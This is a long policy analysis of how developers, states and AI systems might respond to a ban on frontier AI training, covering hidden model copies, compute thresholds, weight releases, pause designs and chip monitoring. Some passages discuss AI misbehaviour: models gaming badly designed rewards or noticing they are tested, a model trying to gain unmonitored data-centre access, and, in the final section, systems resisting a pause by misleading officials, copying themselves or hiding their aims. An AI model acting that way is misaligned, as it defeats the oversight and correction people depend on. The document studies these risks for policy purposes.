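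This matters most for models finished during the transition period. Most proposals would let people keep using existing models, so ordinary ones would not have to be deleted. But if a rush to finish before the ban produced a model that governments judged too dangerous to keep, they would largely have to trust its developer to obey an order to destroy it. The developer would be tempted to keep a copy because nobody could check, and rival states would probably assume that it had.

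A hidden copy would also give a covert project a head start. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one can take only a few. If the model could do AI research, a small site could make progress without a large training run. The MIRI draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for new ones, but inspectors would struggle to enforce that cap on a copy they didn't know about.

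Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster capable of running it and keep its developer under surveillance. Even that might fail, because someone could have taken a copy before the surveillance began. Barnett concludes that preventing such a model from being trained would take far fewer resources than containing it afterwards. This is a strong argument for governments to limit training soon after they announce a ban, rather than let developers finish whatever they can.

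### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The most discouraging precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The convention banning such weapons opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Between those dates, the Soviet government, which had signed it, set up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed new germ weapons while officially making medicines and vaccines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

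In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident and said so publicly the next year, but scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade. Western governments did not understand the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four of the programme's sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied that it existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

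The biological convention had no inspectors, so this history is most relevant to an AI ban that nobody verifies. The inputs to frontier AI are also harder to hide. Soviet scientists could grow bacteria in equipment much like that of a vaccine factory and get most of what they needed within the Soviet Union, whereas a large AI project needs tens of thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers and as much electricity as a town. Using the model may also expose the project. A government that used it for cyberattacks, for example, would show rivals what the model could do.

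In other ways, Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres take up much space. Data centres also have many legal uses. And as AI systems take over more of the research, a covert project will need fewer people, so fewer could defect.

An accident might not prove that a secret project exists either. If a hidden model escaped and attacked other computers, its owner could blame criminals, much as Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. The Soviet programme was large, and each extra employee was another person who might talk, but very few did in a closed society with harsh punishments. Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected, which would be long enough for the hidden AI project to finish in three of the four cases calculated from Gan's model.

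## Research and model releases that a ban might not reach

A developer may be able to improve its models openly during a ban, because most proposals restrict large training runs. It could look for methods that need less compute, train an existing model further, let a model work longer on each question, or train a small model on a bigger one's answers. Developers already do all of these for commercial reasons, so it is hard to tell when one is doing them to avoid a rule.

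### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then compares capability with training compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations to reach today would take 10^25 in about 15 months.

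The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much extra compute improves capability, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families of models, all from Meta. Their estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, and a second method gave ninefold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough | Time until a hundredth is enough |
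|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

A regulator could lower the limit to keep up, but at the central rate the limit would have to fall to a sixth of its previous level every year. Each cut would bring smaller companies and smaller clusters under the rule. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could ever train a dangerous model. Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year.

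A fixed limit on training compute would still slow progress. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would continue if training compute stopped growing. Holding every run at today's size would cut the pace by a little under half. Based on the link they draw between the scale and task length, the length of task that a model can complete would triple each year instead of rising almost eightfold. But the 0.3 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, so the limit might cut the pace by four fifths or by less than a tenth. The calculation also assumes that researchers would find new methods just as quickly without larger runs to test them on.

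Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, writes that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for agreements based on compute. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26. Even so, a rule that started at 10^26, as the testing programme in S. 2938 would, could miss most of the models that a leading developer released this year.

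California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply to the OpenAI break-in, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames reliance on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

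None of this is evidence that a developer has kept a training run small to avoid a law. Companies want cheaper training anyway, and SB 53 requires so little that they would gain almost nothing by avoiding it. A ban would give them a much stronger reason to keep runs small.

### Further training, longer answers and copying

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for solving problems, writing working code or behaving well. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

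| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have blocked little of the company's work except GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining has improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years, so such a limit would now be a serious obstacle. OpenAI took these measurements on a small sample of its own code, so the trend may be partly an artefact.

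A limit on pretraining might also make models less safe. Kaplan warns that it would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score without doing the task. Anthropic's larger models misbehave less in its automated tests, with misbehaviour ratings falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But newer models are better at noticing that they are being tested, so the ratings may understate how much they misbehave.

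A limit on total training operations is harder to avoid because it can also count reinforcement learning. But the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill restricts further training only for models above its threshold, so a developer could keep improving a smaller model until it reached the threshold.

Limits on training do not count inference, the computation a model uses while it works. Reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer, and a halt on training would free chips for this. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference as well if running models for longer made them dangerous, though the amounts needed might be practical only at large sites that inspectors already watch. The developer also has to pay for the extra computation every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training once.

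Learning from another developer's model mainly helps those who are behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. They do this by training on American models' answers, copying methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes using the same training data. If the leaders stopped, their followers could catch up with the last model released but would then have nothing newer to copy. Copying is therefore a less effective way to get around a ban than developing better methods, which can advance the frontier.

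### What two models find about incomplete rules

A developer can aim to stay just below a limit only if it knows exactly where the limit is. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 companies that learn how close to a legal limit to operate, both by trial and error and by copying successful rivals. The share of companies that ended up just inside the limit was 36.7% under a vague rule and 41.1% under a clear one that software could check. Harm to consumers was also higher under the clear rule, at 0.202 on the model's scale compared with 0.175.

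Regularly updating the clear rule reduced the harm a little but had almost no effect on how many companies stayed near the limit. Combining partly random audits with extra reviews triggered by signs of harm worked better. It cut the share of companies near the limit by 3.2 percentage points without raising the planned number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the extra reviews.

He chose the numbers to show how such behaviour could arise, and did not take them from any real industry. But a compute threshold is a very clear rule, so under a limit of 10^25 some developers would probably train models with 9 × 10^24. Such runs would be legal, and harmless at first if the limit was cautious, but they would become more dangerous as methods improved. The closest equivalent to He's extra reviews would be to test models trained just below the limit and restrict any that proved dangerous.

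*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines rules that apply to the wrong company. In its model, a developer builds a general system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the system safer. They share the revenue, which in the simplest version of the model depends only on safety.

Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the developer stops contributing because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 even without its help. The finished product's safety is then 0.49, slightly lower than with no law. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

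A stricter law that covers both companies works much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both gain from the extra safety, but neither would pay for its share unless the law made the other pay too.

A ban on large training runs has the opposite gap, because it binds the developer but may not cover companies that adapt existing models. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, regulating only the developer made products slightly safer. Their warning applies more to a milder law covering only the companies that use AI, which a government might pass instead of a ban. Neither model includes a compute threshold, so they cannot show whether an incomplete ban would be worse than no ban.

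### Publishing weights before a ban

Some actions people take before a ban would be very hard to reverse. Barnett classes new training methods, and the creation or release of a dangerous model, as almost impossible to undo. A state that refuses inspections, by contrast, can later allow them.

Published model weights are the clearest example of a release that a ban might not reach. Anyone can download the model, run it and train it further, and a later law could close the download page but not recall the copies. Governments that never joined the ban could use the weights too, whereas a secretly kept copy helps only whoever has it. Sharing weights with a limited group may not be much safer. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked it to the public within about a week.

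Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both of which took more compute to train than the MIRI draft would allow. Their developers released them for reasons unrelated to a ban, and the idea that a developer would publish weights because it expected one is conjecture.

Encryption offers a good precedent, however. In 1991 a US Senate bill included a statement that communications companies should ensure that the government could read messages. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, responded by rushing to release PGP, a program that encrypts email, for free. The provision never became law, but PGP soon spread abroad. Investigators spent about three years considering whether this had broken export rules, then dropped the case in 1996. Zimmermann gave up little by publishing, whereas a frontier developer would be giving away something it had spent heavily to develop.

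The leading developers therefore have the least reason to publish, especially if a ban would protect their existing models from new competition. A developer further behind earns less from its model, so it would lose less by publishing it. It might also gain customers for its other services, or hope to make the ban look pointless. A company that could not launch a finished model commercially before the ban might publish it rather than leave it unused. Someone who objected to the ban on principle might publish a model regardless of the consequences, and an employee with access could do so without the company's agreement.

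In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi discusses a July 2026 open letter supporting open weights, and critics of the FRONTIER Act who feared that regulators could use it against open models. Thezvi replies that in practice the bill would put no restrictions on them. People who object to such a mild bill would presumably object much more to a ban, though few of them control the weights of a frontier model.

Research methods are equally hard to take back once published. Barnett notes that leading companies still publish ways to spread one training run over many separate sites, which could eventually make small, unmonitored clusters more useful. But Anthropic has kept some of its methods private. When the evaluation group METR reported on the company's pace of progress in November, Anthropic removed the details of what was driving it. McCandlish said that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap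 for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The other reason was commercial secrecy, which might matter less if a ban stopped the company from using the methods itself.

### Whether a halt stores up a sudden jump

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, warned that a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs, might leave people free to improve methods and build more chips. When the ban ended, progress could be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race more intense. This is called the overhang argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a debate from that year, explains that a jump would be worse than the same progress spread out, because developers can find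 and fix problems in a series of slightly better models but not if a far more powerful one arrives all at once.

Critics of compute limits often make this argument alongside the one about better methods, but the two partly conflict. If developers can use new methods in runs below the limit, that progress reaches people during the halt, so the halt mainly stores up the ability to do bigger runs.

In Ho and colleagues' central figures, better methods account for about 54% of recent progress, and more compute presumably accounts for the rest. A rough estimate for a two-year halt can assume that it caps training at the size of today's largest runs, and that the frontier would otherwise have kept advancing at the recent pace.

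| What the halt allows | Progress during the halt | Jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Research, new chips and runs below the limit | 13 months' worth | 11 months' worth |
| Research and new chips, but no training at all | None | 24 months' worth |
| New chips and runs below the limit, but no research | None | 11 months' worth |
| Research and runs below the limit, but no new chips | 13 months' worth | None |
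| Runs below the limit only | None | None |

The table assumes that each restriction works perfectly and that research continues at its usual speed unless the halt forbids it. Under Ho and colleagues' full range, the 11-month jump could be anywhere from 2 to 20 months. A limit at a tenth of today's largest runs would add about eight months to the jump, because developers would also return to their previous run size.

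Limits on chips and on research therefore solve different problems. Chip limits shrink the jump, and they would probably also slow research, because experiments need compute. Research limits stop progress below the threshold, and Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably need some of them. They are harder to enforce than chip limits, since small experiments need so few chips.

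Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that methods matter more than most people assumed in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it.

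During a halt that limited only training runs, developers could use the idle training chips to run AI systems as researchers and find new methods faster than before. This is a stronger objection to such a limit than the original overhang argument. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods could come as early as 2027. Much of the progress from new methods would appear in models below the limit, well before the halt ended. Under a ban on all training that left research unrestricted, the new methods would instead accumulate until training resumed.

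A short halt leaves less time for progress to build up. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next flagship model by six weeks, from November to January, to work on safety and security. Anthropic has also stopped using newly trained models to speed up further development for their first 14 days, a restriction on AI research that does not depend on the size of a training run. Amodei wants the law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. No more than about three months' progress could build up during each pause, unless AI researchers sped up the work in the meantime.

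The effects of a longer halt could depend as much on how it ends as on what it covers. Karnofsky tentatively favoured an American moratorium on larger training runs, even one that didn't restrict chips or methods, if it had broad support and was meant to last until scientists could show that the risks were limited. He opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel. The Sanders–Casar bill would follow its pause with licensing, so regulators could approve larger runs gradually. If a later Congress repealed the law outright, developers could immediately start the largest runs they could afford.

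## How the length and design of the transition change the danger

The longer a transition period lasts, the more capable AI becomes before the ban takes effect. A very short one would leave governments enforcing untested rules. But governments could set different timelines for different measures. Only a few companies carry out the largest training runs, so a government could freeze those within days and then take a year or more to settle the permanent rules.

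### What waiting costs

In November 2026 METR reported that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models on newer, harder tasks. If the doubling continued, it would grow about 3-fold during a 6-month transition, 10-fold in 12 months and 100-fold in 24.

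The last of these figures is little more than an extrapolation. A hundred times 27 hours is well over a year of full-time work, far beyond anything METR has tested. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time is still unreliable. The doubling time has changed too. In March 2025 METR estimated it at about seven months, and at that pace the rise over 24 months would be 11-fold. An approaching ban could speed up the trend or slow it down, since developers might rush to finish models that are nearly ready, while investors might hold back from funding new data centres.

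Task length also does not measure danger. A tenfold rise might only make a model more useful to programmers, or it might enable the model to do AI research by itself.

Delaying a ban could therefore be far more dangerous in some months than in others. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) returns to the 18-month period before AI surpasses human scientists in every field, again with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which developers at full speed complete in the last three months. A three-month delay near the start would then add little danger, but the same delay at the end could allow most of the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

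### What a government could not undo

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that would make it harder to restrain AI, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need much less compute, or become dangerous when run for longer; the creation of a dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without people |
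| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; upheavals such as a war between the United States and China |
| Possible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of credible punishment |

The most important development is the creation of a dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help to build another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to such a model, and once one exists, a ban on training is no longer enough. A long transition gives developers more time to create one, and they would try hardest just before the deadline.

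It might become too late to act without anyone noticing. Developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, and no one knows how many scattered chips would be too many. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

A weakness of this reasoning is that, if the point of no return is always invisible, it supports acting at any time, however early and however great the sacrifice. It is more convincing for measures that require little sacrifice. Barnett's recommendations require fairly little, and none would halt development. The rankings are also the judgement of a researcher at an organisation that wants a ban, and some are debatable. AI companies' political influence, for instance, may be hard to reverse once pensions and government revenue depend on their shares.

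### The case against haste

A government that banned frontier training tomorrow could not check compliance well, because Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Until inspectors can tell training from inference, governments may have to choose between a ban that misses some training and one that stops far more than it needs to. Barnett mentions an extreme version of the broader ban, in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips are getting no power. That would be easy to verify, but it would cut off everyone who uses existing models.

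Sudden rules can also do economic damage that slower ones avoid. With a few months' notice, a developer could move chips from training models to serving customers, renegotiate some contracts and arrange new loans. Without that notice, a company that depends on new investment might fail, and its creditors would want to sell its chips quickly. Those sales could scatter the hardware just as inspectors were trying to find it.

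Laws written in a hurry often contain mistakes. Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks, and the House version of their bill might stop companies from fixing safety faults. A few months of public comment would probably catch problems like these.

A ban that Congress passed in alarm after an accident might not last. The Trump administration dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply. If developers expected a ban to be dropped too, they would keep their teams and chips ready to resume work. Public consent to a ban takes time to build, and voters who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily support stopping AI development.

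Most of these objections apply to permanent rules. A temporary freeze on a few very large training runs would need fewer definitions and inspectors and would not affect existing services. In November the Commerce Department gave suppliers only three days' notice of its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. But the department already had the legal power and staff to control exports, and no American agency has comparable power over AI training.

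### Which responses each design would blunt

No government has tried any of the following designs on frontier AI. The effects in the table are inferences from the incentives that developers and states would face.

| Design | Response it would mainly reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate standstill | Racing while governments negotiate | Hurrying before the standstill |
| Inference-only operation | Continued training at known sites | Preparing training data beforehand |
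| Compute quotas | Lobbying and moving abroad, since companies keep earning | Slower progress |
| Delay before a new model may do AI research | Rushing out a model to speed up the next one | Rushing out a model to sell |
| Backdated cut-off | Rushing out a model to sell | Publishing a model that has lost its market |
| Early declaration of chips | Stockpiling and hidden sites | Chips that smugglers have already moved |
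| Emergency shutdown plans | Racing or attacking for fear that a rival will cheat | Copies of models kept elsewhere |

### A standstill before the talks

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop new training runs, probably by allowing their chips to do only inference. They then negotiate for a long time before training resumes under joint rules. They pause again in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario.

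If training continues during negotiations, the side that is gaining ground has a reason to prolong them, and each side has a reason to improve its position before signing. Freezing training first removes both incentives, at least if each side can see that the other has stopped. It also creates a milder incentive for the leader to stall, because the leader may be content to keep the freeze and never agree to anything else.

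However, a standstill cannot stop developers from rushing before it takes effect. If Congress debated one for six months, developers would have six months' notice. A standstill would work best without warning, but that is hard to reconcile with open debate and informed public consent. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has this problem, because anyone could follow the bill's progress.

When training resumes under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, but not their models' weights. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo describes this as one of four principles. The others are to buy time, spread access to AI widely and keep the progress reversible. Plan A includes the last principle because the world would keep building chips during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race might restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

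Plan A aims to ensure that the new data centres do not survive if the deal collapses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that American chips in Mongolia would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, so China could stop them if it found the United States cheating. Forethought worries about what happens if this safeguard fails. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept AI from improving itself very quickly, the extra chips could cause the sudden takeoff that the deal was supposed to prevent. That added danger matters little to someone who thinks that AI is 99% likely to destroy humanity anyway, but it matters more to someone who puts the risk at 10%.

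A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes restricting the chip supply instead and letting research continue, which might gain 15 to 30 years without leaving a large stock of hardware to destroy. That seems safer if the deal is likely to break. Plan A accepts more chips partly so that powerful, closely watched AI systems can help with safety research before any covert project catches up.

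Another critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan is only half a deal. The plan describes in detail how the two governments would see and destroy each other's computing power, but has no procedures for making decisions together. This gap is serious because the governments would stop first and negotiate afterwards, leaving the hardest decisions for later. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

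### Limits that one country could impose first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to do so. The group worked them out in less than a week and calls them tentative.

The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve outside customers. The group thinks the government could require this now with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Auditors would not need to judge what kind of research a company was doing on its chips, because no research would be allowed on them.

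A company that expected an inference-only period could generate training data beforehand, store it cheaply, and train on it as soon as the pause ended. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, or on records of models attempting difficult tasks, and producing this material takes a great deal of inference. This work would not look like a prohibited training run. The pause would then delay the next model by less than its full length.

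A company could also try to get new data during the pause by having an outside customer generate it and sell it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore prohibit developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. The same rule could make early preparation less useful if it also covered data from before the pause, though a regulator would struggle to establish when a company had generated a particular file.

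Compute quotas come next. In the group's example, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, so auditors would check that the company published its results and most of its code. A company that used its safety quota to improve its products would therefore have to share the improvements with its competitors. The safety quota would start at around 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused it, and rise once the system worked.

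By a rough estimate using Gan's formula for the pace of research, a developer that normally devotes half its compute to making models more capable would see the 18-month period stretch to about 33 months if that share were cut to 5%. If published safety research helped capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, the period would last about 28 months. A quota would therefore slow development considerably but not stop it, and companies could keep paying their debts.

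As an alternative to quotas, the group suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. This would remove one reason to rush, since a model finished just before the rule took effect could not help build its successor for nine months. The wait would also postpone any chance for a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

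The group prefers a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees. A company could advance when it had good evidence of safety. But this option needs the most preparation, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. Both problems make it a poor choice for the first weeks of a transition.

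### Backdated cut-offs

A ban could spare only the models that were on sale before a cutoff date, such as the day its sponsors introduced it. A developer that released a model after that date could sell it until the ban began, but would then have to withdraw it. In the earlier $10 billion example, ending sales when the ban began cut the gain from hurrying by about a third.

Governments already backdate some tax changes. A British chancellor can make a tax change apply from the day of the Budget speech, before Parliament has passed it, so that nobody can rearrange their affairs in between. The US Constitution does not let Congress punish people for acts that were legal at the time, so a backdated US ban could not send anyone to prison for training a model before the ban became law. It could restrict what a company did with the model afterwards, although the company might sue for compensation.

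The cut-off only changes behaviour if developers know about it and believe in it. If Congress added the date at the last minute, it would punish developers for rushing without having prevented the rush. A cut-off would also do little to stop a government that wanted a model for its own use, and it might tempt a company to publish the weights of a model it could no longer sell. The cut-off would therefore work better alongside a rule against publishing weights.

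### Finding the chips early, and turning them off

A register of who owns chips would be more reliable if it began before owners had much reason to lie. If it began years before any ban, it would also give inspectors a record to check against later, so they could ask where missing chips had gone. Barnett suggests fitting the next generation of chips with location trackers that owners cannot disable, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These measures would also help enforce export controls, so a government might want them even if it were not planning a ban.

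A sudden demand that owners declare their chips could look like the first step towards a ban, and some owners might then hide chips they would have declared a year earlier. A routine reporting rule would alarm them less than an emergency one.

Emergency shutdown plans could reassure rivals as well as contain accidents. A government that can stop a data centre quickly has less to fear from a dangerous training run. It also has less reason to attack a rival's site if the rival has agreed to the same controls. The AI Futures Project would expect companies to plan for a model that turns out more capable than expected, or one caught trying to gain unmonitored access to its own data centre. A company that had rushed to finish its last model before a deadline would need such a plan more than most other companies.

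Shutting down one data centre does not help if the model is running elsewhere. Barnett cites a RAND report on what governments could do about a dangerous model that had spread by itself. The report discusses high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and even those might fail.

### The order in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at MIRI do not expect governments to adopt the full agreement soon, so they set it out as a goal and propose stages that build up to it.

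Practical constraints partly determine the order in which the measures take effect. Countries can outlaw large training runs on the first day, but inspectors cannot check compliance until each country has found its chips and gathered them in monitored facilities. Until then, compliance would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and on each government's control over its own companies.

Barnett, who helped write the draft, recommends that before any of this, governments track existing chips, keep chip-making concentrated in few places, pay for research on monitoring, and require developers to report what their models can do. He also recommends that Washington and Beijing start exchanging information. Each step would shorten the gap between adopting a ban and being able to enforce it.

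Building up to a ban in stages avoids much of the risk of haste, but it warns everyone what is coming. Plan A's standstill gives less warning but carries more risk of haste. Governments could combine the two fairly easily by registering chips and developing monitoring now, then freezing the largest training runs as soon as they decide to negotiate a halt.

### Whether a pause would buy enough time

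A pause before AI becomes very dangerous is useful mainly if people learn to make AI safer in the meantime. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the scenario, a rival would catch up if the leader fell more than 12 months behind schedule, so the period, planned for 18 months, can last at most 30.

Without any safety research, the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research must halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if every chip is used for safety research, so the work takes at least about 17 months. But the assumed speed of safety research is a guess, chosen to fit the AI Futures Project's own judgements. If the true speed is below 57% of Gan's figure, no policy can fulfil both promises.

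Gan finds one policy that works if research proceeds at 69% or more of the assumed speed. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows its original schedule a year late. By then its total compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of its chips, leaving the rest for safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive without public money. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work if research proceeds at between 57% and 69% of the assumed speed.

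In this model, the risk depends heavily on when the pause begins. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed research chips moved to safety, cuts the risk to 15%. An inference-only pause stops helping if it begins after about month 15 of the 18, because the most dangerous model so far stays in use and little AI progress remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of earlier findings became useless as AI advanced, the best time to start would be around month 9. Under those assumptions, starting at once would leave a 30% risk, only slightly worse than the 27% from waiting.

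These results favour a short transition, but they depend on development resuming and on the danger ending when the period does. A permanent ban would avoid the remaining steps. In the model, a slowdown can also backfire. If safety research achieved nothing, the equivalent of a compute quota would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer as capabilities increased.

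Growing chip stocks also limit how long two countries can safely pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) describes a case where one country is six months ahead when both stop. If the other secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it had made most of its progress by copying the leader and would have less to copy as the gap closed. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, catching up would take only 8.6 months if it restarted after one year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

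The leader then has less time to notice and restart its own programme, so it needs more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. Gan calculates how long cooperation remains worthwhile for both:

| Change to the example | Cooperation remains worthwhile until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | Month 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
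| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The dates come from invented values for what each country gains and loses, so they are not forecasts, but the direction of change is more informative. The time to respond shrinks in the model only because compute keeps growing, so a limit on new chips would help a long halt last. Negotiating during a standstill also uses up time. If monitoring equipment took a year and a half to prepare, it would arrive just as the deal in this example was about to fail.

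Fear of AI can also weaken the deal. When Gan replaces the example's milder risks with the 75% scenario, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let a rival cheat than restart development. The leader's threat to respond becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. MIRI would reply that a rival that took the danger just as seriously would not want to cheat.

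### Whether AI systems would respond themselves

One argument against a pause, made in August 2026, is that it would set AI systems against people. A system would have a motive to resist if the pause would frustrate goals that lasted beyond a single task. To act on that motive, it would also have to know that a ban was likely, which a model with access to the news could easily learn, and have some means of preventing it, such as misleading officials or copying itself elsewhere.

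Nobody has shown that current models have lasting goals of that kind. If they do, a pause is unlikely to be what turns them against people, because safety training, monitoring and shutdown would frustrate the same goals. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions, even without a pause. Most proposals would also leave existing models running and stop only the development of new ones. A pause might provoke a hostile system, but that system would be weaker than it would be after another year of training.

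The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. Kokotajlo warns that a capable system that understood its situation could hide its aims until it no longer needed to.

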